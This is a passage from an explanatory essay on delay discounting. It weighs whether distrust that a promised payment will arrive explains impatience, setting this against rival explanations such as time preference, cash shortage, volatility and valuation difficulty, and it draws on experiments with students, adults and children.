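| 1: stated the chance first | 49.1% | 48.6% |
| 2: usual instructions | 56.3% | 65.8% |
| 2: had to remind the experimenter | 33.9% | 37.0% |
| 3: saw calendar dates | 57.3% | 56.5% |
| 3: saw numbers of days | 46.9% | 45.2% |

The value of the payment fell roughly in proportion to its stated chance of arriving, as the default account predicts for someone who values every yuan equally. Requiring people to remind the experimenter lowered the stated chance by 40 per cent and the value by 44 per cent. Replacing dates with numbers of days lowered the chance by 18 per cent and the value by 20 per cent.

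The reminder, however, adds a chore as well as a risk, and for 40 yuan a student might take less money now just to avoid the chore. The added risk also comes from the student's own memory, so the experiment provides little evidence about distrust of the payer. The stated chances also vary between samples. Students in the third experiment who saw numbers of days faced nearly the same conditions as the reminder group in the second, but their average stated chance was 13 points higher.

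The effect of calendar dates is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a settled belief about default. A payer's chance of going bankrupt is the same whether the wait is described as 15 days or as ending on 16 January. Students who saw dates felt that the waits were shorter, and Jiang and Dai estimate that how long the wait felt accounts for about two thirds of the effect of a delay on the stated risk.

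Takahashi and colleagues had suggested such a mechanism as an alternative to Sozou's. Suppose a person assumes a constant hazard rate *h*, but a wait of *t* feels like *α* ln(1 + *βt*), so that each extra month adds less to the felt length than the month before. Then the stated survival probability is

e^(−*hα* ln(1 + *βt*)) = (1 + *βt*)^(−*hα*).

This is the same kind of curve that Tannira and Bettencourt derive from uncertainty about the hazard rate. People's answers can therefore follow a hyperbola even if they are not reasoning about an unknown hazard rate.

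### Changing the payer's character

Distrust of the payer is easier to study when only the payer changes. Michaelson, de la Vega and colleagues (2013), in *Delaying gratification depends on social trust*, wrote short descriptions of a trustworthy, an untrustworthy and a neutral character. In their first experiment, 78 people read all three descriptions, rated each character's trustworthiness, and then chose between sums that each character offered now or later. People were least willing to wait for the untrustworthy character's money. But because they rated trustworthiness before choosing, many could have guessed what the researchers expected.

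The second experiment made this harder to guess. Each person read about only one character, saw a computer-generated face to match, and rated the character after choosing. They chose between an imaginary $5 now and $11 to $34 after 4 to 150 days. Among the 138 people in the analysis, those paired with the untrustworthy character again discounted more steeply. Discounting did not detectably differ between the trustworthy and neutral characters.

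Michaelson and colleagues suggest that trust matters mainly below some threshold. A simpler explanation is that small differences in the chance of default barely change the value of a promise. If one character has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting and another has a 1 per cent chance, the second's promise is worth only 4 per cent more. A character who defaults half the time cuts the value of the promise in half. The offers were also generous. A person who didn't mind waiting should choose $5 now over $11 later only if the chance of default were above about 55 per cent. However, the researchers asked participants to rate the characters, not to estimate the chance of default, so nobody knows how likely participants thought default was.

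Dislike could also have played a part. *Face Mask Reduces the Effect of Proposer's (Un)Trustworthiness* (Cannito, Anzani and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which untrustworthy faces made people less willing to wait and also less willing to gamble. Participants knew that chance decided the gambles, so doubt about the person cannot explain their caution there. In the paper's own experiment on delay, 42 people imagined offers from people in surgical masks who would have no role in paying the money. Untrustworthy faces increased discounting compared with no face, but so did a neutral male face, and the differences between trustworthy, neutral and untrustworthy faces were not significant. The evidence for a separate effect of dislike is therefore thin and comes from imaginary money.

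### Children and broken promises

In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for an adult to come back with another. Psychologists long regarded it as a measure of self-control. In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) asked whether it also measures the child's belief in the adult's promise.

An adult gave 28 children, aged three to five, an art project. She offered each child a jar of worn crayons and promised better supplies to those who waited, then made a similar offer with a small sticker. Half the children got what she had promised both times, and the other half got only an apology each time. She then gave each child a marshmallow and promised a second if the child waited to eat it.

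Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, repeated the procedure with 75 three- and four-year-olds and added a third group. In that group, the adult said she was keeping the best supplies for herself, but came back with others the child could use.

| Study | What the adult had done | Average wait | Children who waited all 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
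| Kidd and colleagues | Kept both promises | 12.0 minutes | 9 of 14 |
| Kidd and colleagues | Broke both promises | 3.0 minutes | 1 of 14 |
| Pesch and Koenig | Kept both promises | 12.2 minutes | 18 of 25 |
| Pesch and Koenig | Broke both promises | 8.9 minutes | 10 of 25 |
| Pesch and Koenig | Kept the best for herself | 6.6 minutes | 7 of 25 |

The adult's behaviour came first and children were assigned to it at random, so neither after-the-fact justification nor a difference in upbringing can explain the gap. The size of the gap is less certain, because broken promises had a much smaller effect in Pesch and Koenig's study than in the original. The technology news site Silicon Canals reports that University of Michigan researchers, who tested 60 children in 2020, also found a smaller effect.

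A broken promise might also make children less likely to wait by disappointing them, since an upset child may have less self-control. Kidd and colleagues found no systematic difference between the groups in how much the children smiled and fidgeted at the start of the wait. Pesch and Koenig asked children to rate their own mood and found no difference either. In another experiment, 34 children aged three to six only watched an adult deal honestly or dishonestly with someone else (CU Boulder, 2016). According to Pesch and Koenig, children who had seen the adult lie were less likely to wait, even though she had not let them down.

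Pesch and Koenig's third group is harder to interpret. The selfish adult did bring supplies, so children who judged her only by what she delivered had some reason to expect the marshmallow. The children may have waited less because they expected her to keep the best for herself again. But they also gave her fewer coins in a later sharing game, where it didn't matter whether she would keep her promise, so resentment may have shortened their waits too.

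Children may also be unsure when the adult will come back, rather than whether she will. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* argues that when people don't know how long a wait will last, having already waited a long time can be a reason to expect more waiting ahead, so it can be rational to wait for a while and then give up. A child who has just seen an adult fail twice might expect her to take longer, and so eat the marshmallow. This explanation applies less to an offer of $110 on a fixed date.

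### Why a promise of certainty may change little

If doubt makes people impatient, reassurance should make them more patient. Downey, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived reward certainty in the assessment of delay discounting*, tested this by telling one group that payment was certain. American adults chose between an imaginary $500 now and $1,000 later, and the researchers changed the wait after each choice until they found the delay that halved the value of the $1,000. One group saw the words "100% chance of" before both sums. Afterwards everyone rated, from 0 to 100, how certain they were that they would get the $1,000 after various waits.

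Among the 283 people whose answers passed the quality checks, the label raised the ratings by 9.7 points on average but did not significantly change discounting. People with higher ratings were still more patient, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.39 depending on how the researchers summarised the ratings.

The label may still have had an effect. With the label, the estimated wait needed to halve the value of the $1,000 was about twice as long as without it, but the margin of error ran from one sixth shorter to five times as long. Jiang and Dai's reminder changed the stated chance of payment by 22 points, more than twice as much as the label did, and their study used real money.

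People have good reasons not to believe a label that calls a delayed payment certain. A swindler can promise certainty as easily as a generous sum, so someone who doubts the payer has little reason to trust the label. Even an honest payer cannot guarantee that the recipient will be able to collect. The ratings fell by about 0.14 points for each month of delay in both groups, or 44 points over the longest wait of 26 years. The average participant was 39 and could reasonably wonder about being alive at 65. Downey and colleagues add that participants may have been confused to learn that the money was both imaginary and certain.

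Children seem to respond to promises from people they deal with. In *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* (2025), children aged five and six waited longer when a partner promised to wait too than when the partner sounded unsure. Unlike a label on a questionnaire, a promise to another child commits the partner who makes it.

The second difficulty is that the label also raised confidence in immediate payment. Participants who saw it were more certain of getting the $1,000 even when it was due now, and Downey and colleagues think they probably felt the same about the $500. Under expected utility, the choice depends on the ratio of the chance of getting the later payment to the chance of getting the immediate one. If someone puts these chances at 70 per cent for the $1,000 later and 90 per cent for the $500 now, adding 10 points to both raises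 the ratio only from 0.78 to 0.80.

The label could even make a person less patient if she is especially drawn to certainty. Suppose she sees a 90 per cent chance of receiving the immediate payment and a 70 per cent chance of receiving the later one. Prelec's weighting function, from the earlier section on certainty, gives these chances weights of 0.72 and 0.55, so the later payment counts for 0.76 as much as the immediate one. If the label raises the chances to 100 and 80 per cent, the weights become 1 and 0.62 and the ratio falls to 0.62, because making a nearly sure payment sure helps the immediate option more than the later one. A fair test would therefore need a reassurance that raises confidence only in the later payment.

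### How much doubt there is to remove

Reassurance can also fail because the chooser had few doubts to begin with. Downey and colleagues suggest that lowering confidence may change choices more than raising it does. Michaelson and colleagues' second experiment fits this, since people were no more willing to wait for a trustworthy payer than for a neutral one. Kidd and colleagues' results point the other way. Children in their study waited about 12 minutes for a reliable adult, compared with about six minutes in older studies where children had no special evidence about the adult. The procedures differed slightly, however.

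Jiang and Dai's second experiment gives a rough measure of how much doubt about payment matters under ordinary instructions. They estimated how much of the effect of delay on the value of money came through students' stated chance of being paid. The share was about 12 per cent among students given the usual instructions and about 42 per cent among those who had to remind the experimenter.

The 12 per cent figure may understate the influence of even this smaller group of doubts. The Tokyo students' answers show that the chances people state are a poor measure of the beliefs they act on, and errors in measuring a belief make its influence look smaller than it is. But the students given the usual instructions valued the delayed money more highly than their stated chances justified, so they probably had milder doubts than they reported.

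## How the default account compares with its rivals

Even someone who trusts the payer completely might take $100 today over $110 in a year. She may dislike waiting, need the money now, want her wealth to grow quickly, be unsure what the $110 will be worth, or find the comparison hard to work out.

### Impatience without any risk

To separate pure time preference from default, an experimenter has to make both payments equally safe.

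Laury, McInnes and colleagues (2012), in *Avoiding the Curves*, came close to doing this. They offered a 50 per cent chance of $200 in three weeks or a slightly higher chance of the same $200 in twelve weeks, and raised the later chance in steps up to 64.7 per cent. Because the prize never changes, the shape of the utility function cancels out. Someone with a yearly discount rate *ρ* is indifferent when

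*q*₁ = *q*₂ / (1 + *ρ*)^(9/52),

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the chances of the sooner and later prize. The average rate was 12.2 per cent a year, which means that a 50 per cent chance in three weeks was worth about as much as a 51 per cent chance in twelve. At that rate, $110 in a year is worth about $98 today to someone who values every dollar equally, so she would take the $100.

Like any front-end delay, this one would not remove doubts that grow with the wait. A 2 per cent chance of something going wrong between the third and twelfth weeks would be enough to produce the whole 12.2 per cent discount rate. But that is a risk of about 11 per cent a year, which seems high for a research team, so something other than distrust probably accounts for much of the rate.

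Other careful estimates are lower. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2011), in *Discounting Behavior*, estimated an average rate of 5.6 per cent among 413 Danish adults after correcting for the curvature of utility. A person with this rate who values every dollar equally would wait for the $110. If her utility were the square root of the payment alone, she would narrowly prefer the $100, because the larger sum would give her only 4.9 per cent more utility.

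Some impatient people also give in to temptation when a payment is immediate. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a paper on decisions about personal data, proposes a way to tell temptation from uncertainty. People who expect to be tempted should want to commit in advance, while people who are unsure what will happen should want to keep their options open. Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji's experiment found little demand for commitment, which by this test is slight evidence against temptation. But people who do not foresee their own temptation would not ask for commitment either.

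### Shortage of cash

The credit-card debtor described at the start should take the $100 no matter how much she trusts the payer. She would take it whether the offer came from a stranger or a government agency, whereas someone worried about default would wait for the agency's money.

A person with no debt may still be too poor to wait. Tannira and Bettencourt model this with a utility function that counts only spending above a subsistence level. The yearly return that the person needs in order to wait is

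*ρ* + *ηg* × *c*/(*c* − *m*),

where *ρ* is her pure time preference, *η* measures the curvature of utility, *g* is the rate at which she expects her spending to grow, *c* is her spending and *m* is the subsistence level. Suppose *ρ* and *g* are both 2 per cent and *η* is 1. If she spends twice the subsistence level, she needs a return of 6 per cent, so she waits for the $110. If she spends only a tenth more than subsistence, she needs 24 per cent and takes the $100. An experimenter would conclude that she had become far more impatient, although her attitude to waiting is the same in both cases.

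A shortage of cash could also make default matter more. In this model, people near subsistence are extremely risk averse, so losing a payment would hurt them badly. An experimenter who finds that poorer people take the sooner option more often therefore cannot tell whether they do so because they need cash now or because they are wary of default. Offering them low-interest loans would help to distinguish the two, because a loan removes the need for cash today but not the doubt about next year's payment.

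### Maximising the growth of wealth

*Microfoundations of Discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, 2020) assumes that payment is certain and that people choose whichever option makes their wealth grow faster. Their choice then depends on whether taking the sooner payment frees them to pursue another opportunity, and on whether wealth earns interest.

Suppose first that it doesn't matter when she can pursue her next opportunity. Without interest, she always chooses the larger sum. With interest, she compares $110 with what $100 would grow to in the bank, as in the savings example.

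Now suppose that she is like a freelancer who can start a new project only after finishing the last one. Ignoring interest, she divides each payment by the time until she receives it. If the sooner payment is due after *H* years and the later one after another *D* years, she values a later dollar at

1 / (1 + *D*/*H*)

of a sooner one. This is a hyperbola, so she can change her mind as the dates approach. Given $100 in ten years or $110 in eleven, she is indifferent, because both pay $10 a year. A year later, the $100 pays $11.11 a year and the $110 pays $11, so she prefers the $100.

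In the standard choice, however, the sooner payment comes at once, so its growth rate is infinite, and the same rule would have the freelancer take $1 today over $1 million next year. Adamou and colleagues recognise that the model becomes unrealistic when the sooner date is very close. The rule also fails to predict some choices between distant dates. It implies that people will prefer 100 florins in 26 weeks (3.85 a week) to 110 in 30 weeks (3.67 a week), but 63 per cent of Keren and Roelofsma's subjects chose the larger sum. The freelancer is also a poor model of the standard choice because waiting for $110 does not usually stop anyone from earning money in the meantime.

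If wealth also earns interest, the model predicts that richer people are more patient. In Adamou and colleagues' example, someone who can earn 3 per cent interest chooses between $1,000 in one year and $2,500 in two. If she starts with $500, her wealth grows at about 1.1 a year with the sooner payment and 0.9 with the later one, so she takes the sooner. If she starts with $5,500, the rates are about 0.19 and 0.21, so she waits.

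Critics of the default account object that it adds risk to a problem that explicitly describes the payments as certain. They accept that risk is a good explanation when it is substantial, as for a predator that lets a small animal go and may catch nothing else. But they think the account fails when the real risk is negligible, as in many experiments. This criticism is weaker if subjects do not believe the payments are certain, because their choices depend on the risk they perceive, and the Tokyo and Chinese students reported a great deal of it.

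### A later reward of uncertain worth

Even when a promise is sure to be kept, the value of what it delivers can change unpredictably. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* (2024), by Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, proposes that people discount a delayed reward in proportion to its volatility, or how fast its size changes at random.

Three experiments with 158 people in total tested whether uncertainty can cause discounting without any threat of non-payment. Participants first learned how the prices of certain products moved, then chose when to sell them. They discounted future sales more when prices were more volatile. The effect also appeared with real-life delays of up to four months. In a larger online sample, people who reacted more strongly to volatility also discounted delayed rewards more in a separate task. These results are good evidence that uncertainty alone can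 cause discounting.

It is less clear that volatility matters for a fixed sum of money. In Tannira and Bettencourt's formula, volatility reduces the growth rate of a reward by

*ησ*²/2,

where *η* is the coefficient of relative risk aversion and *σ* (sigma) is the yearly volatility. To make $110 in a year worth no more than $104, *σ* would have to be about 24 per cent for someone with an *η* of 2, and about 47 per cent for someone with square-root utility. The buying power of $110 is nowhere near as unpredictable in a country with stable prices. If uncertainty about inflation amounts to 2 per cent a year, the penalty for someone with an *η* of 2 is 0.04 percentage points.

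The formula also suggests a test with people who value every dollar equally. Their *η* is zero, so they are indifferent to volatility, but they still object to default because it lowers the average payment.

### Difficulty in valuing delayed sums

People may also discount delayed money oddly because they find its value hard to work out. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this idea with problems that require similar reasoning but no waiting. In a normal problem, they asked what sum today was as good as, say, $50 in twelve months. In the matching problem, which they call a mirror, they replaced the delayed $50 with $50 "shrunk" twelve times, by 4 per cent each time. Participants received the shrunk sum immediately, so the right answer was about $31, and any other answer could cost them money.

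The experiment's 500 participants each answered 18 normal problems and 18 mirrors. In the mirrors, people valued a sum too low after a few rounds of shrinking and too high after many. Their answers implied a yearly discount rate that fell as the number of rounds grew, although the true rate was constant. The measured rate fell by 4.8 percentage points for each extra twelve rounds in the mirrors and by 5.6 points for each extra year in the real delays, so the pattern was 86 per cent as strong without any wait. People who gave low values in one kind of problem also tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.34).

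Two other findings support the same conclusion. Enke and colleagues asked another 645 people how certain they were that each answer reflected what the delayed money was worth to them, after checking that participants did not confuse this with certainty about being paid. They also repeated some questions to see if the answers changed. In decisions where people were fully confident and consistent, the discount rate declined only 10 per cent as much as in the others. The decline became steeper when the researchers replaced the sums or dates with arithmetic expressions and set a 25-second limit.

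*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) offers a similar explanation, but with a prediction that could distinguish it from the default account. If people have to name a waiting time instead of a sum, they should make the opposite errors, overvaluing payments in the near future and undervaluing distant ones. The belief that a payer might default gives no reason to expect this reversal. The paper suggests that difficult comparisons exaggerate whatever true hyperbolic discounting there is, rather than causing all of it.

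Discount rates also fell in the mirrors, which involve no wait and so no chance of default. Much of the decline may therefore come from errors, which makes a falling rate weak evidence about what people think of the payer. This undermines one argument for the default account, which is that a falling rate is a sign of doubt about the hazard rate.

The experiments provide much less evidence on why people discount at all. Even confident, consistent people discounted delayed money, so impatience or distrust could still determine their basic rate. A correlation of 0.34 means answers to the mirror problems account for about 12 per cent of the variation in answers to the normal problems. This understates the connection, because people's answers to the same question vary over time, but other causes could still explain much of the variation.

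Errors do not explain present bias either. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments back by four or six months, the measured yearly rate fell by 4.2 points in the real delays but rose by 3.8 points in the mirrors. The fall is also hard to explain by default, because participants were told to assume no risk of non-payment. Some may have doubted the payer anyway, but they had less reason to in a version with food-delivery vouchers. The vouchers appeared in people's accounts within ten hours, whichever date they became valid, and the researchers sent reminders before they became valid and before they expired. Moving both dates back still lowered the rate by 4.1 points.

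The mirror method has critics. Oprea first used it for lotteries, in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), where people valued a sure 10 per cent of $25 much as they valued a 10 per cent chance of $25. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and attributed this result to the 75 per cent of subjects who made mistakes on the comprehension questions. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea argued that the pattern still holds among the other 25 per cent when measured by the average answer instead of the median. The same doubt may apply to the mirrors of delay, since confused participants could have treated them as real delays. It does not affect the findings on confidence and consistency, which did not use mirrors.

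### Four hypotheses about discount rates

A good explanation should also fit the way discount rates vary with the offer. In *Discount Rates Inferred from Decisions*, the 1989 study described at the start, Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil compared four hypotheses using the answers of 204 students. The answers ruled out a single rate for every offer. They fitted both implicit risk and added compensation, the idea that people want compensation for any change in their financial position. They gave little support to market segmentation, the idea that rates differ because people treat different kinds of transaction as separate markets.

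The implicit-risk and added-compensation accounts make different predictions when people face the same choice but were originally due different payments. Suppose one person is due $100 today and can wait a year for $110, while another is due $110 in a year and can take $100 today instead. If only the risk of default matters, both should choose the same way, because the possible payments are identical. If people want compensation for changing the original plan, the first will demand a lot to wait and the second will give up little to be paid early, so both will tend to keep it.

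Benzion and Yagil (2002), in *Decisions in financial economics*, repeated the approach with three groups that differed in their education and knowledge of economics. This time the results supported the market segmentation and implicit risk hypotheses, but only weakly supported the added compensation hypothesis. Implicit risk is the only hypothesis that did well in both studies. However, the more educated groups had lower discount rates, closer to market interest rates. Studying economics does not make a payer more reliable, so this difference probably depends more on how well people calculate or whether they think of their savings.

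### Why people wait for larger sums

People discount larger sums less. The default account can explain this only if people see larger promises as safer. *Risk inherent in delay accounts for magnitude effects in intertemporal decision making* (Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski, 2018) examines whether they do.

In one study, 141 Polish students imagined receiving either 100 zlotys (about $26) or 20,000 zlotys after waits of one month to 20 years. A second study asked 145 others about losing the same sums. After choosing between immediate and delayed amounts, the students stated how certain they were that the delayed gain or loss would happen. The table averages their answers over the 20 years, on a scale where 1 means full value or complete certainty throughout.

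| Imagined outcome | Value of the delayed sum | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 100 zlotys | 0.310 | 0.305 |
| Gain of 20,000 zlotys | 0.432 | 0.446 |
| Loss of 100 zlotys | 0.605 | 0.442 |
| Loss of 20,000 zlotys | 0.494 | 0.414 |

Students thought the larger gain was more certain, and they discounted it less. Across the group, the values and certainties for gains were also very close, as the default account predicts for people who value every zloty equally. But the match was much weaker for individual students, with correlations of only 0.25 for the small gain and 0.41 for the large one.

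Białaszek and colleagues estimated how much of the effect of the gain's size came through certainty. The larger gain raised the value by about 0.12 in total, of which 0.049, or 40 per cent, came through students' greater confidence. The remaining 60 per cent was no longer statistically significant, but with 139 students, that does not show it was zero. Perceived risk therefore probably explains part of the size effect, and the study's title overstates the finding.

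Even that part is uncertain, because students were always asked about certainty straight after making their choices. Białaszek and colleagues admit that students may have felt surer of large gains because they had just discounted them less. They also consider wishful thinking, in which students think large gains likelier because they want them more. Wishful thinking should also have made students think small losses likelier than large ones, but that difference was small and not significant.

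Choices involving stated risks make the problem harder for the default account. When the same students chose between sure sums and lotteries, they were much less willing to take risks with 20,000 zlotys than with 100. If a delay were just another risk, they should have discounted the larger delayed sum more. The default account works only if their extra confidence in receiving large payments outweighed this extra caution. But in the lottery-ticket experiment described earlier, people thought a larger prize was less likely, so people are not always more confident of receiving larger sums.

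Some rival explanations more easily account for why people are more willing to wait when the sums are larger. Suppose someone owes $500 on a credit card at 20 per cent interest and has no savings. If she takes $100 now and pays down the card, she will owe $120 less in a year, which is better than receiving $110 then. If she takes $5,000 now, paying off the card saves her $600, and the other $4,500 grows to only $4,680 in the bank. The total is $5,280, so she does better to wait for $5,500.

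A fixed cost of collecting a payment could also help explain the size effect, but Andersen and colleagues found no evidence of one in their Danish data. Enke and colleagues cite experiments by Samuel Gershman and Rahul Bhui suggesting that errors in judging value contribute to the effect.

### Why people discount gains more than losses

When the chooser is the one who owes money, default means that she never has to pay. Suppose she owes $100 today and can pay $110 in a year instead. If she postpones, she keeps the $100, which grows to $104. Postponing therefore makes sense if

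110 × (1 − *p*) < 104,

which means that her chance of escaping the debt must be above 5.5 per cent. This is the same as the break-even default probability for a gain, so equal doubt about gains and losses gives equal discount rates.

To explain why people discount losses less than gains, the default account must assume that future losses seem more certain than future gains. This is reasonable, since creditors chase debts and debtors often hope their creditors will forget. If someone sees a 6 per cent chance that a payer will default but only a 1 per cent chance of escaping her own debt, she will want at least $110.64 next year in place of $100 today, a rate of 10.6 per cent, but will agree to pay at most $105.05 next year to postpone a $100 debt, a rate of 5.1 per cent.

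*Gain/Loss Asymmetry in Risky Intertemporal Choice* suggests that people may instead be optimistic about controlling the odds or size of future losses. They would then discount losses more than gains, contrary to the usual finding. Because the default account can explain either result, only evidence about people's beliefs can show whether it is right.

In the Polish studies, students were more certain of losing 100 zlotys than of gaining them, as the default account requires, and they discounted the loss much less. For 20,000 zlotys, however, they were slightly less certain of the loss than of the gain but still discounted the loss less. This is only a rough test, because Białaszek and colleagues did not design the studies for this comparison, and different students answered about gains and losses. A more direct problem for the default account is that students who were less certain of a loss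 did not reliably discount it more. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.12, and neither was significant.

Another explanation is dread. Waiting for a loss is unpleasant, so delay makes the loss feel worse, while ordinary discounting makes it feel smaller. Tannira and Bettencourt show that if a person discounts at 5 per cent a year and each year of dread is as bad as losing a further 2.5 per cent of the amount, she will at first seem to discount the loss at only 2.5 per cent. If each year of dread is as bad as losing a further 7.5 per cent, she will want to take the loss at once.

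Choices between penalties give the clearest test, because many people accept a larger penalty now over a smaller one later. The chance of escaping a debt can't justify this, since it makes the later penalty more attractive. Dread or something like it must therefore explain at least some choices about losses, although it doesn't affect the choice between $100 and $110.

### What each explanation predicts

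The table below shows the effect of four changes on someone who prefers $100 today to $110 in a year. Any guarantee covers every reason for non-payment, and she believes it. In the last column, she does the same arithmetic but receives the result today, as in the mirrors.

| Explanation | Later payment guaranteed | Equal risk added to both options | Both dates pushed back | Delay removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
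| Default risk under expected utility | Waits | No change | More willing to wait if the hazard rate she perceives falls with time | No discounting |
| Default risk with a certainty effect | Waits | More willing to wait | More willing to wait | No discounting |
| Pure time preference | No change | No change | More willing to wait only if she is present-biased | No discounting |
| Shortage of cash | No change | No change | More willing to wait if the shortage will have passed | No discounting |
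| Growth of wealth | No change | No prediction yet | More willing to wait if the sooner payment frees her for another opportunity | No discounting |
| Volatile reward | No change unless its value is also fixed | No change | No change if volatility is constant | No discounting |
| Difficulty in valuing sums | No change | No clear prediction | No more willing to wait | Apparent discounting remains, with a falling rate |
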